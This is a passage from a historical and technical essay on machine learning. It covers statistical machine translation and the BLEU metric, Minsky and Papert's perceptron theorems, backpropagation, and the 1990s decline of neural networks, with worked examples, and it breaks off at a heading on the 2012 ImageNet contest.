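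Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, thought IBM had done rather better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled SYSTRAN, and the scores support this. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) called the approach "innovative if not yet entirely proven".

Researchers switched to statistical methods before the methods had been proven. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) plots two independent surveys of papers at meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics and describes the shift towards empirical work as "striking". Dyer (2013), in *Call for Abstracts*, calls 1993 a watershed, the year of the IBM paper and the first Workshop on Very Large Corpora. Even Pangloss, a rule-based system, was given a trigram language model. Brown and Frederking (1995), in *Applying Statistical English Language Modeling to Symbolic Machine Translation*, used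 the model to choose between alternative translations, which had been the user's main job.

The switch was still a reasonable bet. In about five years, a small group had nearly matched an established commercial system. The group's methods contained little French grammar and should work for any two languages with enough translated text.

### From words to phrases

Brown and Mercer left IBM in 1993 for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund. The next big improvement in translation came around 2002, when researchers began to translate groups of words instead of single words. Such a group is called a phrase, but it doesn't have to be a grammatical unit.

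A phrase-based system usually begins by using the IBM models to align the words in its parallel corpus. It then collects every pair of phrases in which no word is aligned with a word outside the pair. In the earlier example, it would store "has been implemented" with *a été mis en application*. It would not store "implemented" with *mis en*, because *application* is also aligned with "implemented". To translate a new sentence, the system divides it into phrases it has seen before, looks up their translations and tries them in different orders.

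Translating short phrases as units solves many of the problems that the IBM models could not handle. "Will give" can be translated as *donnerai*. Brown and his co-authors had already noticed that "left high and dry" is *échoué* in French for a boat but *en plan* for a person, and a phrase table can store both. Short phrases also include some context, so "run the program" and "run the race" can have separate entries.

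The scoring changed too. Instead of multiplying two probabilities, most systems added up a longer list of measurements:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₙhₙ

Each h is usually the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability of the phrase translations in one direction or the other, or the probability of the output under the language model. Another h might penalise translations of the wrong length. The developers tune the weights λ on a sample of translated text. With only the translation model and the language model, equally weighted, the formula ranks translations in the same order as IBM's original.

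Phrase-based systems had trouble with anything that depended on words far apart, and they tended to leave out verbs. Way describes an Arabic sentence with no verb, which a standard system translated as "The two sides on the role of the World Trade Organization". In the language model's training text, "sides on" was more common than "sides" followed by any one suitable verb.

Researchers found it surprisingly hard to improve translations with grammar, though it had seemed the obvious remedy. Way cites a 2003 experiment in which grammatical restrictions on the phrases made translations worse. In a 2008 comparison of Arabic-English systems, two more elaborate designs, one explicitly based on syntax, did not consistently outperform a phrase-based system that could move words up to twelve places.

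### BLEU

Tuning and comparing systems requires frequent testing, and human judges are slow. The DARPA evaluation of January 1994 took 30 people a day each, at an average of 769 judgments per person. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced an automatic score, BLEU, which compares a machine's output with one or more human translations of the same text:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

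Here p₁ is the proportion of words in the output that also occur in a human translation, p₂ is the proportion of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄, for four-word sequences. A word or sequence counts no more often than it occurs in a human translation, so a machine can't score well by printing "the the the". B is a penalty for output that is too short. If the output has c words and the human translation has r, B is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

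Like the word error rate in speech recognition, BLEU let developers test a change within minutes and laboratories compare systems on the same texts. But it rewards matching words rather than meaning. The human translation of Way's Arabic sentence was "The two sides highlighted the role of the World Trade Organization". A system with some added grammar produced "The two parties reaffirmed the role of the World Trade Organization", which is much better than the version with no verb, even though "parties" and "reaffirmed" don't match the human translation.

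BLEU can easily give the worse translation a higher score. If we leave out an abbreviation, "(WTO)", that the standard system had added at the end, all three sentences have eleven words, so B is 1. The version without a verb matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 sequences of four, which gives a score of 0.70. The grammatical version matches 9, 7, 5 and 4, and scores 0.63. Developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole set of texts, where some of these accidents cancel out. Yet in a 2007 competition, human judges clearly ranked a system with this kind of grammar first, and the automatic scores did not reflect that ranking.

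Way also cites work showing that such scores are unsuitable for comparing statistical systems with rule-based ones, so one annual competition left the final ranking to human judges. Developers made the problem worse by tuning the weights λ to maximize the BLEU score, which Way calls the tail wagging the dog.

### A free service for the public

Google launched a public statistical translation service in April 2006, beginning with Arabic and English. Franz Och, who had helped develop the phrase-based methods and the method for tuning their weights, led the work. Google kept using SYSTRAN's rule-based system for most other languages until late 2007, when it switched to its own statistical one.

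People had found machine translation useful before statistical methods were widely used. *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*, written after about 35 years of research, reports that many people were using raw machine output with apparent benefit at a US government translation centre in Dayton, Ohio, and at the European Commission. Companies had sold more than 6,000 translation systems in Japan alone. Statistical methods made it much cheaper to add a language. Way says that by 2009 newcomers could build a competitive system very quickly from free software and free parallel text, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament.

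In 2014 Prószéky complained, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, that statistical translation was repeating the history of rule-based translation. Before 1966, researchers had added word endings, then syntax and then some meaning to their rule-based systems, but the quality of the translations was still not good enough. He wrote that researchers had since made the same three additions to statistical systems, with the same disappointing result, and he asked how long the European Union's decision makers would have to wait.

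## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, proved mathematically that certain kinds of perceptron can't recognise some quite simple patterns, whatever their weights. The critics of machine translation and speech recognition relied instead on tests, cost figures and examples such as the box in the pen. Minsky and Papert published their first results in 1967 and their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. The mathematics holds up, and the argument since then has been about which machines it applies to.

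### How a perceptron learns

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) used the word "perceptron" for a large family of networks. The simplest kind is built like the Mark I but with a single response unit, and training changes only the weights on that unit's inputs. Each association unit detects a feature of the picture by switching on for certain combinations of lit sensors. The response unit outputs "yes" if the weights of the active features add up to more than zero.

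Suppose three features have starting weights of 1, 2 and −2. Picture A activates features 1 and 3 and should get a "yes". Picture B activates features 2 and 3 and should get a "no". Each correction adds 1 to the weights of the active features after a wrong "no" and subtracts 1 after a wrong "yes".

| Picture | Sum | Answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 2 = −1 | No (wrong) | 2, 2, −1 |
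| B | 2 − 1 = 1 | Yes (wrong) | 2, 1, −2 |
| A | 2 − 2 = 0 | No (wrong) | 3, 1, −1 |
| B | 1 − 1 = 0 | No (right) | 3, 1, −1 |
| A | 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes (right) | 3, 1, −1 |

The first correction fixed A but spoiled B, which the starting weights had got right, and the second correction spoiled A again. The perceptron convergence theorem shows that if any set of weights classifies all the pictures correctly, and the trainer keeps showing every picture, the perceptron will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it started with. The proof uses a quantity that every correction lowers by at least a fixed amount and that can't fall below a certain value, so the corrections have to stop.

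Rosenblatt acknowledged that his original proof was inadequate and that several colleagues had helped repair it. He also said that a shorter proof by Papert contained several logical errors.

The theorem is only useful if suitable weights exist. Rosenblatt proved that some perceptron can handle any classification, but his construction needs a separate association unit for every possible picture. For the Mark I's 400 sensors, that means 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 10¹²⁰, and the machine had 512. He called the construction "clearly uneconomical", and he proved that whenever there are more pictures than association units, some classification has no solution.

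This kind of counting is a poor measure of usefulness, because most ways of dividing a large set of pictures in two are random, and nobody would want to teach them. Minsky and Papert asked whether people cared about any of the impossible classifications.

### Exclusive-or

The best-known impossible case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Take a single threshold unit connected directly to two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to satisfy four conditions:

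- With neither input on, it stays off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first on, it switches on, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second on, it switches on, so w₂ > θ.
- With both on, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ isn't negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four, and training can't find any.

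In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) gave the same argument for the opposite function, which is true when the two inputs are equal, and called it "almost trivial". Rosenblatt had already written in 1962 that a network with its sensors connected directly to the response unit couldn't handle every classification, and he left the proof to the reader.

His own machines had association units in between, and one suitable unit solves the problem. If it switches on only when both inputs are on, its output is x₁x₂, and the response unit can test whether

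x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.

The sum is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with the right feature can therefore compute exclusive-or easily, although a single unit with two inputs cannot.

### How many points a feature must see

The extra feature helps because it depends on both points together. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked how many points a single feature must depend on to make other patterns recognisable. If features were unlimited, there would be nothing to prove, because one of them could be the right answer. They therefore studied features that are each computed from only part of the picture.

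Minsky and Papert call a yes-or-no property of a picture a predicate. Their main measure of a predicate is its order, the smallest number k for which some weighted sum of features, each examining at most k points, gives the right answer for every picture. Exclusive-or has order 2. The table gives other examples for pictures made of black and white squares on a grid.

| Property of the picture | Order |
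|---|---|
| It has more than M black points | 1 |
| It has exactly M black points | 2 |
| It is a single solid convex figure | At most 3 |
| It is a hollow square | 3 |
| It has an odd number of black points | The number of points in the picture |
| All its black points are connected | Grows with the size of the picture |

The result for convexity is surprising because convexity seems to depend on the whole shape. A figure is not convex if two of its points have a white point midway between them. Each feature can check one such set of three points, and the perceptron classifies the figure as convex if no feature switches on. But a low order doesn't make a perceptron practical. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, this method needs millions of features, and one stray white point inside the figure changes the answer.

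### Parity and the averaging argument

Parity is the question of whether the number of black points is odd. With two points, it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has the highest order possible, so at least one feature must depend on every point in the picture. A perceptron with 400 sensors would get some picture wrong even if each of its features used 399 sensors.

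The proof starts by reducing all features to masks. A mask is a feature that switches on when every point in a given set is black. Any feature that examines k points can be written as a weighted sum of masks of at most k points each. For example, "exactly one of these two points is black" can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The next step is to average the weights. Suppose weights of 5 and 1 recognise a property of two points that doesn't depend on which point is which. Swapping the points changes nothing, so weights of 1 and 5 must also work. For every picture, the totals from both sets of weights fall on the correct side of the threshold, and so does their average. Weights of 3 and 3 therefore work too.

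The same reasoning applies to any number of points. Rearranging the points doesn't change parity, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements and give every mask of the same size the same weight. Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem generalizes this. If every rearrangement in some group leaves a property unchanged, and those rearrangements turn the available features only into one another, then any features that the rearrangements turn into each other can have equal weights.

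After the averaging, the total depends only on n, the number of black points. A picture with n black points switches on n single-point masks, n(n − 1)/2 two-point masks, and so on, so if no mask has more than k points, the total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k.

For parity, this polynomial must be at or below the threshold when n is 0, above it when n is 1, at or below it again when n is 2, and so on up to the number of points in the picture. It therefore has to cross the threshold once for each point. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least the number of points. For exclusive-or, single-point features give a straight line, which can't rise above the threshold and then come back down.

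The group invariance theorem also limits perceptrons whose features each examine a single point. Suppose such a perceptron must give the same answer wherever a figure appears on a grid whose opposite edges join. Sliding the figure can move any point to any other, so by the theorem, all the weights can be equal. The perceptron can then measure only the figure's area.

### Connected figures

A picture is connected if one can get from any black point to any other without leaving the black area. The easiest theorem about connectedness concerns features that each depend on only a small region of the picture.

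Three long horizontal lines lie one above another. At each end, a short vertical link joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both links go to the top line, the bottom line is cut off and the figure isn't connected. Moving either link to the bottom line connects the figure, but moving both cuts off the top line.

No feature depends on both ends of the drawing, so moving the left link changes the perceptron's total by the same amount wherever the right link is. If both links start at the top, moving either one alone must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both raises it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the resulting figure as connected. The argument is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the drawing in place of the two inputs.

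The result for order is stronger because it limits only how many points a feature can examine, not where they are. Minsky and Papert considered a block of rows in which every odd row is black. The figure is connected only if each even row contains at least one black square as a bridge. They proved that if there are m even rows and each is long enough, some feature must examine at least m points. To prove this, they averaged the weights over all rearrangements within a row and then counted threshold crossings, as for parity.

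The order of connectedness therefore has no upper limit as pictures get larger. By the time the 1967 paper went to press, Minsky and Papert had shown that the order grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. According to their book, on a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join, some features must each examine many hundreds of points. A perceptron with randomly chosen features is unlikely to contain the right ones.

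### How large the weights become

A perceptron can compute parity if one of its features covers the whole picture, but the weights become absurdly large. With three points, the perceptron can give each single point a weight of 1, each pair −2 and the triple 4. One black point then gives a total of 1, two give 2 − 2 = 0, and three give 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. Each extra point in a mask doubles the size of its weight. Minsky and Papert proved that when the features are masks, no choice of weights avoids this growth.

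With only 20 points, parity needs all the million or so possible masks, and the largest weight is more than 500,000 times the smallest. A trainer who changes weights by 1 at a time would need more than 500,000 corrections for that weight alone. Storing all the weights would take about twice the memory of a complete list of the pictures with an even number of black points.

Minsky and Papert concluded in their book that no simple analogue device, like the Mark I's motor-driven controls, could store the range of weights that some patterns need once a picture has more than about 20 points. They also thought that people had made too much of the convergence theorem. A real machine has a finite number of settings, so trying them all would also eventually find a solution. The perceptron's advantage therefore depends on how much faster it learns, and for some geometric patterns its learning time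 grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

Some kinds of machine can recognize these patterns easily. A program that looks at one point at a time can compute parity by remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. The 1967 paper also gives a program that can test most ordinary figures for connectedness while keeping track of only two positions in the picture.

Rosenblatt had made much the same comparison in 1962. He wrote that a simple perceptron would have to represent every possible sequence of a million digits in order to add up a million digits. A machine that could attend to one digit at a time and keep a running total would need only about 100 million states. He also said that simple perceptrons could learn relations such as "the triangle is inside the circle" only by rote, one example after another. Minsky and Papert proved how severe such limits were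 for particular patterns.

### Theorems and opinions

The theorems about order apply to a perceptron with one layer of trainable weights and a limit on how many points each feature can examine. They also require the right answer for every possible picture. A postal machine that misreads one digit in a hundred might still be very useful, and the theorems don't establish whether a perceptron could reach that accuracy.

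H. D. Block, a mathematician who had helped Rosenblatt with *Principles of Neurodynamics*, thought the title of Minsky and Papert's book was "seriously misleading". In a review quoted in *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), he complained that they used "perceptron" for only a restricted part of the general class, though he also praised their "mathematical virtuosity". Block was right about the word, since Rosenblatt's definition included networks with many layers and with feedback. But the theorems do cover the randomly wired machines that, according to Minsky and Papert, Rosenblatt's group had studied most.

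In their introduction, Minsky and Papert also dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". They estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines and called the results "generally disappointing", because the machines did well on very simple problems and rapidly got worse on harder ones. They gave no measurements to support this judgement, but it is quite plausible. Rosenblatt himself had listed excessive size, slow learning and poor generalisation among the faults of his simple perceptrons.

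Minsky and Papert said they were not against machines that learn. They thought adjusting weights could work well when someone had chosen features to suit the task, as Arthur Samuel had in his draughts-playing program. They saw little hope in giving a high-order problem to a general-purpose perceptron whose features nobody had chosen for that problem. Their theorems support this view for a single trainable layer. They had proved much less about networks that could learn their own features, which would need neither random features nor hand-picked ones.

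### Networks with more layers

Minsky and Papert knew that another layer removes some of the limits. In 1967 they discussed machines designed by A. Gamba in which every feature is itself a threshold unit connected to the whole picture. Parity then becomes easy. The first unit in the middle layer switches on if there is at least one black point, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The response unit gives them weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Three black points switch on three units, for a total of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give a total of 0. A picture of 20 points needs 20 of these units instead of a million masks.

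The extra layer also helps with combined conditions. A perceptron with single-point features can test whether region A has more black points than region C, or whether region B has more than C. But no perceptron of fixed order can test whether both are true for regions of every size. In Gamba's design, a separate middle unit tests each condition, and the response unit switches on if both middle units are active.

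Minsky and Papert were nevertheless "quite certain" that "deeper geometric properties" would remain out of reach. They conjectured that recognising connected figures would take roughly as many middle units as there are possible closed curves on the grid, an astronomical number. They offered no proof and admitted they didn't understand such machines very well. Order was no use as a measure when every middle unit could take input from the whole grid, and they had found no way to apply the averaging argument to the weights inside the middle layer.

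Minsky and Papert returned to the question near the end of the 1969 book. In an extract on Quotewise, a quotation website, they point out that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units. They clearly didn't believe that layered networks were incapable of computing these functions. They worried that such networks were too general for any interesting theory.

Quotewise also reproduces the famous remark, which comes shortly afterwards. Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and see no reason to suppose that any of them carry over to networks with many layers. But they think it important for researchers "to elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They add that someone may discover "some powerful convergence theorem", or a deep reason why there isn't one.

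O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. But Minsky and Papert had called it an intuition, which some readers mistook for a theorem, and had asked other researchers to test it.

The same passage does contain one general result about many layers. If a network has no loops and the order is limited at every layer, it can compute only predicates of limited order. That overall limit can be much higher than the limit at each layer. If each unit takes 10 inputs from the layer below, a unit four layers up can depend on 10⁴ points, which is every point in a 100 by 100 picture.

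Minsky still defended the criticism more than forty years later. In *The problem with perceptrons*, a 2011 interview, he said that a machine needs internal loops to count the objects in a picture, and that people had believed a "false rumor" that networks without loops had escaped the problem. His claim about loops is too strong as stated, because for pictures of any fixed size, Rosenblatt's construction with one unit per picture can answer any yes-or-no question about the number of objects without them. The open question was how many units a sensible design would need.

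Nobody in the 1960s had a good general way to train the middle layers. The perceptron rule works because the trainer knows the correct output of the response unit, but nobody specifies the correct output of a middle unit. If a network with two middle units gets exclusive-or wrong, the fault may lie in the weights going into either of them or in the weights coming out, and the trainer can't tell which from the wrong answer. Since each unit was either fully on or fully off, a small change to a middle weight usually didn't change the answer, so the trainer couldn't tell whether the change was in the right direction.

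Rosenblatt was working on this problem well before the book appeared. *Principles of Neurodynamics* includes a section, "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures", on changing the weights between the sensors and the association units, and he argued that such corrections had to involve chance. A later report from his group, by Kesten, Kesler and colleagues, included a note on convergence in four-layer perceptrons and simulations of a five-layer perceptron that analysed speech sounds. Neither line of work produced a widely adopted method. Researchers later adopted backpropagation, which became well known only after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

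## How networks with hidden layers overcame the perceptron's limits

Hidden layers, as researchers now call them, are the layers between a network's input and its output. Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or. Both receive the inputs x₁ and x₂ with weights of 1. The first hidden unit, h₁, switches on if their sum is above 0.5, and the second, h₂, switches on if it is above 1.5. The output unit switches on if h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5.

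| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one on) | h₂ (both on) | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Off |

This is the smallest case of the counting design that Minsky and Papert had described for parity. Someone who knows the answer can set these weights by hand, but Rosenblatt's generation had no reliable way for a network to learn them from examples.

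### How backpropagation works

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave each hidden unit an error signal calculated from the errors of the units it feeds. They first replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve, the logistic function:

σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

The sigmoid function σ(a) rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when a is 0. Its slope at any point is σ(a) × (1 − σ(a)).

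In a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, hidden unit j computes

hⱼ = σ(aⱼ), where aⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + bⱼ

and the output unit computes

y = σ(z), where z = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c.

The biases bⱼ and c are thresholds with the sign reversed. If the correct answer is t, the error is E = ½(t − y)².

Training needs to know how E responds to a small change in each weight. A change in vⱼ affects z, which affects y, which affects E. By the chain rule of calculus, one multiplies the rates of change along this path:

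∂E/∂vⱼ = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × hⱼ

The path from a hidden unit's weight is longer, because a change in wⱼᵢ affects aⱼ and hⱼ before it reaches z:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × xᵢ

The two formulas begin with the same factors, (t − y) × y(1 − y), whose product is the output unit's error signal, δ. The hidden unit's error signal is δⱼ = δ × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ), which is the output's signal sent back through the weight vⱼ. The program adds ηδhⱼ to vⱼ and ηδⱼxᵢ to wⱼᵢ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. This is gradient descent, in which each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error.

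With more layers, the program repeats the backward step for each layer, and a hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the signals that come back from all of them. The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, whereas changing the weights slightly, one at a time, to measure their effects would take a separate run for every weight.

### One update with numbers

Suppose we keep the hand-built network's weights but replace its units with smooth ones. For the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units output σ(0.5) = 0.622 and σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The network's output is then σ(0.622 − 0.378 − 0.5) = 0.437, when it should be 1.

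The output's error signal is 0.563 × 0.437 × 0.563 = 0.139. The hidden units' signals are 0.139 × 1 × 0.235 = 0.033 and 0.139 × (−1) × 0.235 = −0.033. With a learning rate of 1, the weights change as follows.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, from h₁ to the output | 1 | +0.086 | 1.086 |
| v₂, from h₂ to the output | −1 | +0.052 | −0.948 |
| c, output bias | −0.5 | +0.139 | −0.361 |
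| w₁₁, from x₁ to h₁ | 1 | +0.033 | 1.033 |
| b₁, bias of h₁ | −0.5 | +0.033 | −0.467 |
| w₂₁, from x₁ to h₂ | 1 | −0.033 | 0.967 |
| b₂, bias of h₂ | −1.5 | −0.033 | −1.533 |
| w₁₂ and w₂₂, from x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights from x₂ stay the same because x₂ was off. The output for this pattern rises from 0.437 to 0.497. But the output when both inputs are off, which should be 0, also rises, from 0.424 to 0.472. As with the perceptron, the trainer has to keep going through all the patterns until the corrections become small.

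Backpropagation does not work with hard-threshold units. Their output is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the slope is zero, and so is every product in the formulas that contains it. At the jump, the slope is infinite. Linear units have a usable slope, but two linear layers can only do what one can. The logistic curve avoids both problems. Bernard Widrow, who had trained networks in the 1960s, later wrote that researchers then never thought of backpropagation, largely because nearly all of them used hard-threshold units.

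The weights also have to start unequal. If two hidden units begin with identical weights, they receive identical corrections and stay identical, so Rumelhart and his co-authors began with small random values.

### Who had the idea earlier

Several people had worked out most of backpropagation before 1985. Olazaran traces the name to Rosenblatt's 1962 book. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers used very similar calculations in control theory, the mathematics of steering rockets and industrial processes. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general technique for computing derivatives backwards through a program, but he did not apply it to neural networks.

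In about 1970, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, took papers on backpropagation to Minsky. Werbos recalled arguing that real neurons fire at varying rates, so a model of them could have derivatives. By his account, Minsky answered that every neural modeller used on-off units and that the work was not promising. Minsky also remembered the visit. He told Olazaran that the idea was "certainly trivial" and that he hadn't considered it practical, because it converged slowly and he expected it to get stuck.

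Werbos's thesis committee doubted that the method was enough for a doctorate, so in his 1974 thesis he applied it to forecasting nationalism, as the political scientist Karl Deutsch had suggested. In a paper he presented in 1981, he pointed out that the method could train neural networks, but he failed to get support for doing so.

Werbos believes that the idea of backpropagation spread from him by word of mouth, but Rumelhart denied having heard of him until well after publication. Independent discovery seems more likely, because David Parker in the United States and Yann Le Cun in France arrived at similar schemes at about the same time, and Rumelhart's group credited both.

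### What the 1986 papers demonstrated

The 1985 report became a chapter of the widely read 1986 book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and a short version appeared in *Nature* that October. In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation differed from the perceptron's learning rule in its ability to create useful new features. Minsky and Papert had shown how much a perceptron depended on having the right features, and backpropagation offered a way to learn them.

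Besides the derivation, the chapter reports experiments that addressed a worry about learning with hidden units. A perceptron is guaranteed to learn any problem it can solve, but a network with hidden units might get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck. In the run they described most fully, a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output learned the task in 558 passes through the four patterns.

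They also trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs. The networks solved it by counting, much like the design that opens this section, although nobody had programmed them to count. In another task, a network had to reproduce eight patterns after passing each through three hidden units. It learned a code for the patterns in which some units were half on.

These networks had seen every possible input during training, so they might have memorised the answers. A more informative test used sequences in which two letters determined the four digits that followed. The network trained on 20 of the 25 possible sequences, then completed four of the other five correctly. It completed all five when the experiment was repeated from different starting weights.

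Rumelhart and his co-authors concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about multilayer machines was "misplaced". They acknowledged that they had no guarantee of finding a solution and had not yet tried many very complex problems.

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg soon tried a harder problem. Their network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce written English. It processed seven letters at a time and had 80 hidden units and about 18,000 weights. After roughly twelve hours of computing, it was 95 percent accurate on its 1,024 training words and 78 percent accurate on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system with handwritten rules, was better, but NETtalk had taken only a summer to develop.

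Many researchers entered the field in the late 1980s. Olazaran cites a survey of publications that counted about 200 people working on neural networks in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. About 1,500 people attended a conference in San Diego in 1987, and DARPA began a study of neural networks that October.

### The reply of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with the original text and a new prologue and epilogue. They wrote that they had thought of updating the theory but found that little of significance had changed since 1969.

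Minsky and Papert regarded backpropagation as just an efficient form of hill-climbing, which is the same method as gradient descent but seeks a maximum instead of a minimum. They said everyone in the early days had known that hill-climbing worked on easy problems but usually became impractical on large ones. The four-input parity network had needed 2,825 presentations of each of its 16 patterns, or 45,200 trials. They said nobody could tell whether this was a good or bad result without a theory of why it took so many.

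Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, made a similar complaint about exclusive-or, which a network had taken 2,232 trials to learn. He pointed out that learning to output yes for 1-0 is easy, as is learning to do so for 0-1, but learning both in one network is harder. He and Minsky had proved that for some perceptron tasks, there is no limit to the extra work such a combination requires. He wanted evidence that the new networks avoided this problem before anyone made claims about the mind. The published examples were all "toy-sized", and he warned that networks "scale very badly".

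Papert also rejected the view that faster computers had made the revival possible. He credited a change of intellectual fashion, since the demonstrations ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was probably right that faster machines were unnecessary, at least for exclusive-or. But the reliance on small machines also meant that researchers had barely tried more powerful ones, and that the experiments so far could not show how badly the method would scale.

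His warning was reasonable in 1988. Minsky and Papert had said in 1969 that no good would come of experiments that ignored what happens when a small model is "scaled up to a usable size", and results from a network with a few dozen weights are weak evidence of how one with millions will behave. Their description of the theory was fair too. But "little of significance had changed" was a poor summary, because researchers had by then found a usable way to train hidden layers, which the 1969 book had asked for.

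### Why parity is still hard

Later results on parity itself support Minsky and Papert. Tesauro and Janssens measured the training time for two to eight inputs, after tuning the learning rate and other settings for each size, in *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning* (1988). It grew roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. If that continued, going from 8 inputs to 20 would take nearly 17 million times as long.

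Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a version in which only some of the inputs count and the network has to discover which. With about 30 inputs, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training, even though it was large enough to represent the answer.

Gradient descent gets practically no information about how to learn a parity function of many inputs, because the gradient points in almost the same direction whichever parity is correct. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n inputs, one for each choice of which inputs count. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all input patterns, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the correct answers only through their correlation with a pattern of sensitivities, which are the amounts the network's output for each input would change if a weight changed.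 Suitably scaled, the squares of one such pattern's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. The average square is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ, which for 30 inputs is less than one in a billion.

Other methods solve the problem easily. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a few more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve the equations and identify the relevant inputs. The failure is therefore due to gradient descent rather than the task, and it depends on having many relevant inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained standard networks to learn parities that depended on only a few inputs.

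Minsky and Papert were right that a network may be unable to learn something it can represent, but they wrongly expected the same trouble with most large practical problems. Parity is unusual because changing any relevant input reverses the answer, so knowing only some of those inputs doesn't help. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one dot changes, and a network that has learned to detect fur already recognizes cats better than chance.

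### Out of favour again

Olazaran predicted in 1991 that the controversy would not end in rejection this time. For a while the prediction looked right. Le Cun and others had trained networks to read handwritten postcodes, and by 1997 the textbook *Machine Learning* ranked neural networks among the most effective methods known for interpreting complex sensor data. But interest was already moving elsewhere. In the foreword to the 2017 reissue of the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Bottou writes that neural network research "died again" and came back two decades later as deep learning.

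Networks with hidden layers gave way to other learning methods more than to the symbolic AI that Minsky and Papert had favoured. The most important was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed in the early 1990s. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. To draw curved boundaries, it can use products of the inputs, such as x₁x₂, which solves exclusive-or, without calculating each product separately. In effect it is a perceptron with a huge set of fixed features and a better training method. Its error surface has no false minima, so training reliably finds the best solution, and its theory was much more satisfactory than that of networks with hidden layers.

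Networks with many hidden layers were difficult to train. As the error signal passes back through the network, each layer multiplies it by the slope of the logistic curve, which is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, the signal after ten layers is at most 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, or less than a millionth, so the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, called the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 thesis. Large weights can prevent it but may make the signal grow far too large instead.

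Most collections of labelled pictures were also small by later standards, and a network with many weights can memorise a small collection instead of learning patterns that apply to new pictures. Training a large network on the computers of the time could take weeks.

At least for reading digits, the loss of interest in neural networks went further than the results justified. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, Le Cun's network of 1998 got 0.95 percent wrong. By 2002 a support vector machine had cut the error rate to 0.56 percent, but a network from Microsoft reached 0.4 percent the following year. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland reached 0.35 percent with an ordinary layered network and plain backpropagation. They used more layers, slightly distorted copies of the training digits and a graphics processor, a chip built for video games that does many simple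 calculations at once.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

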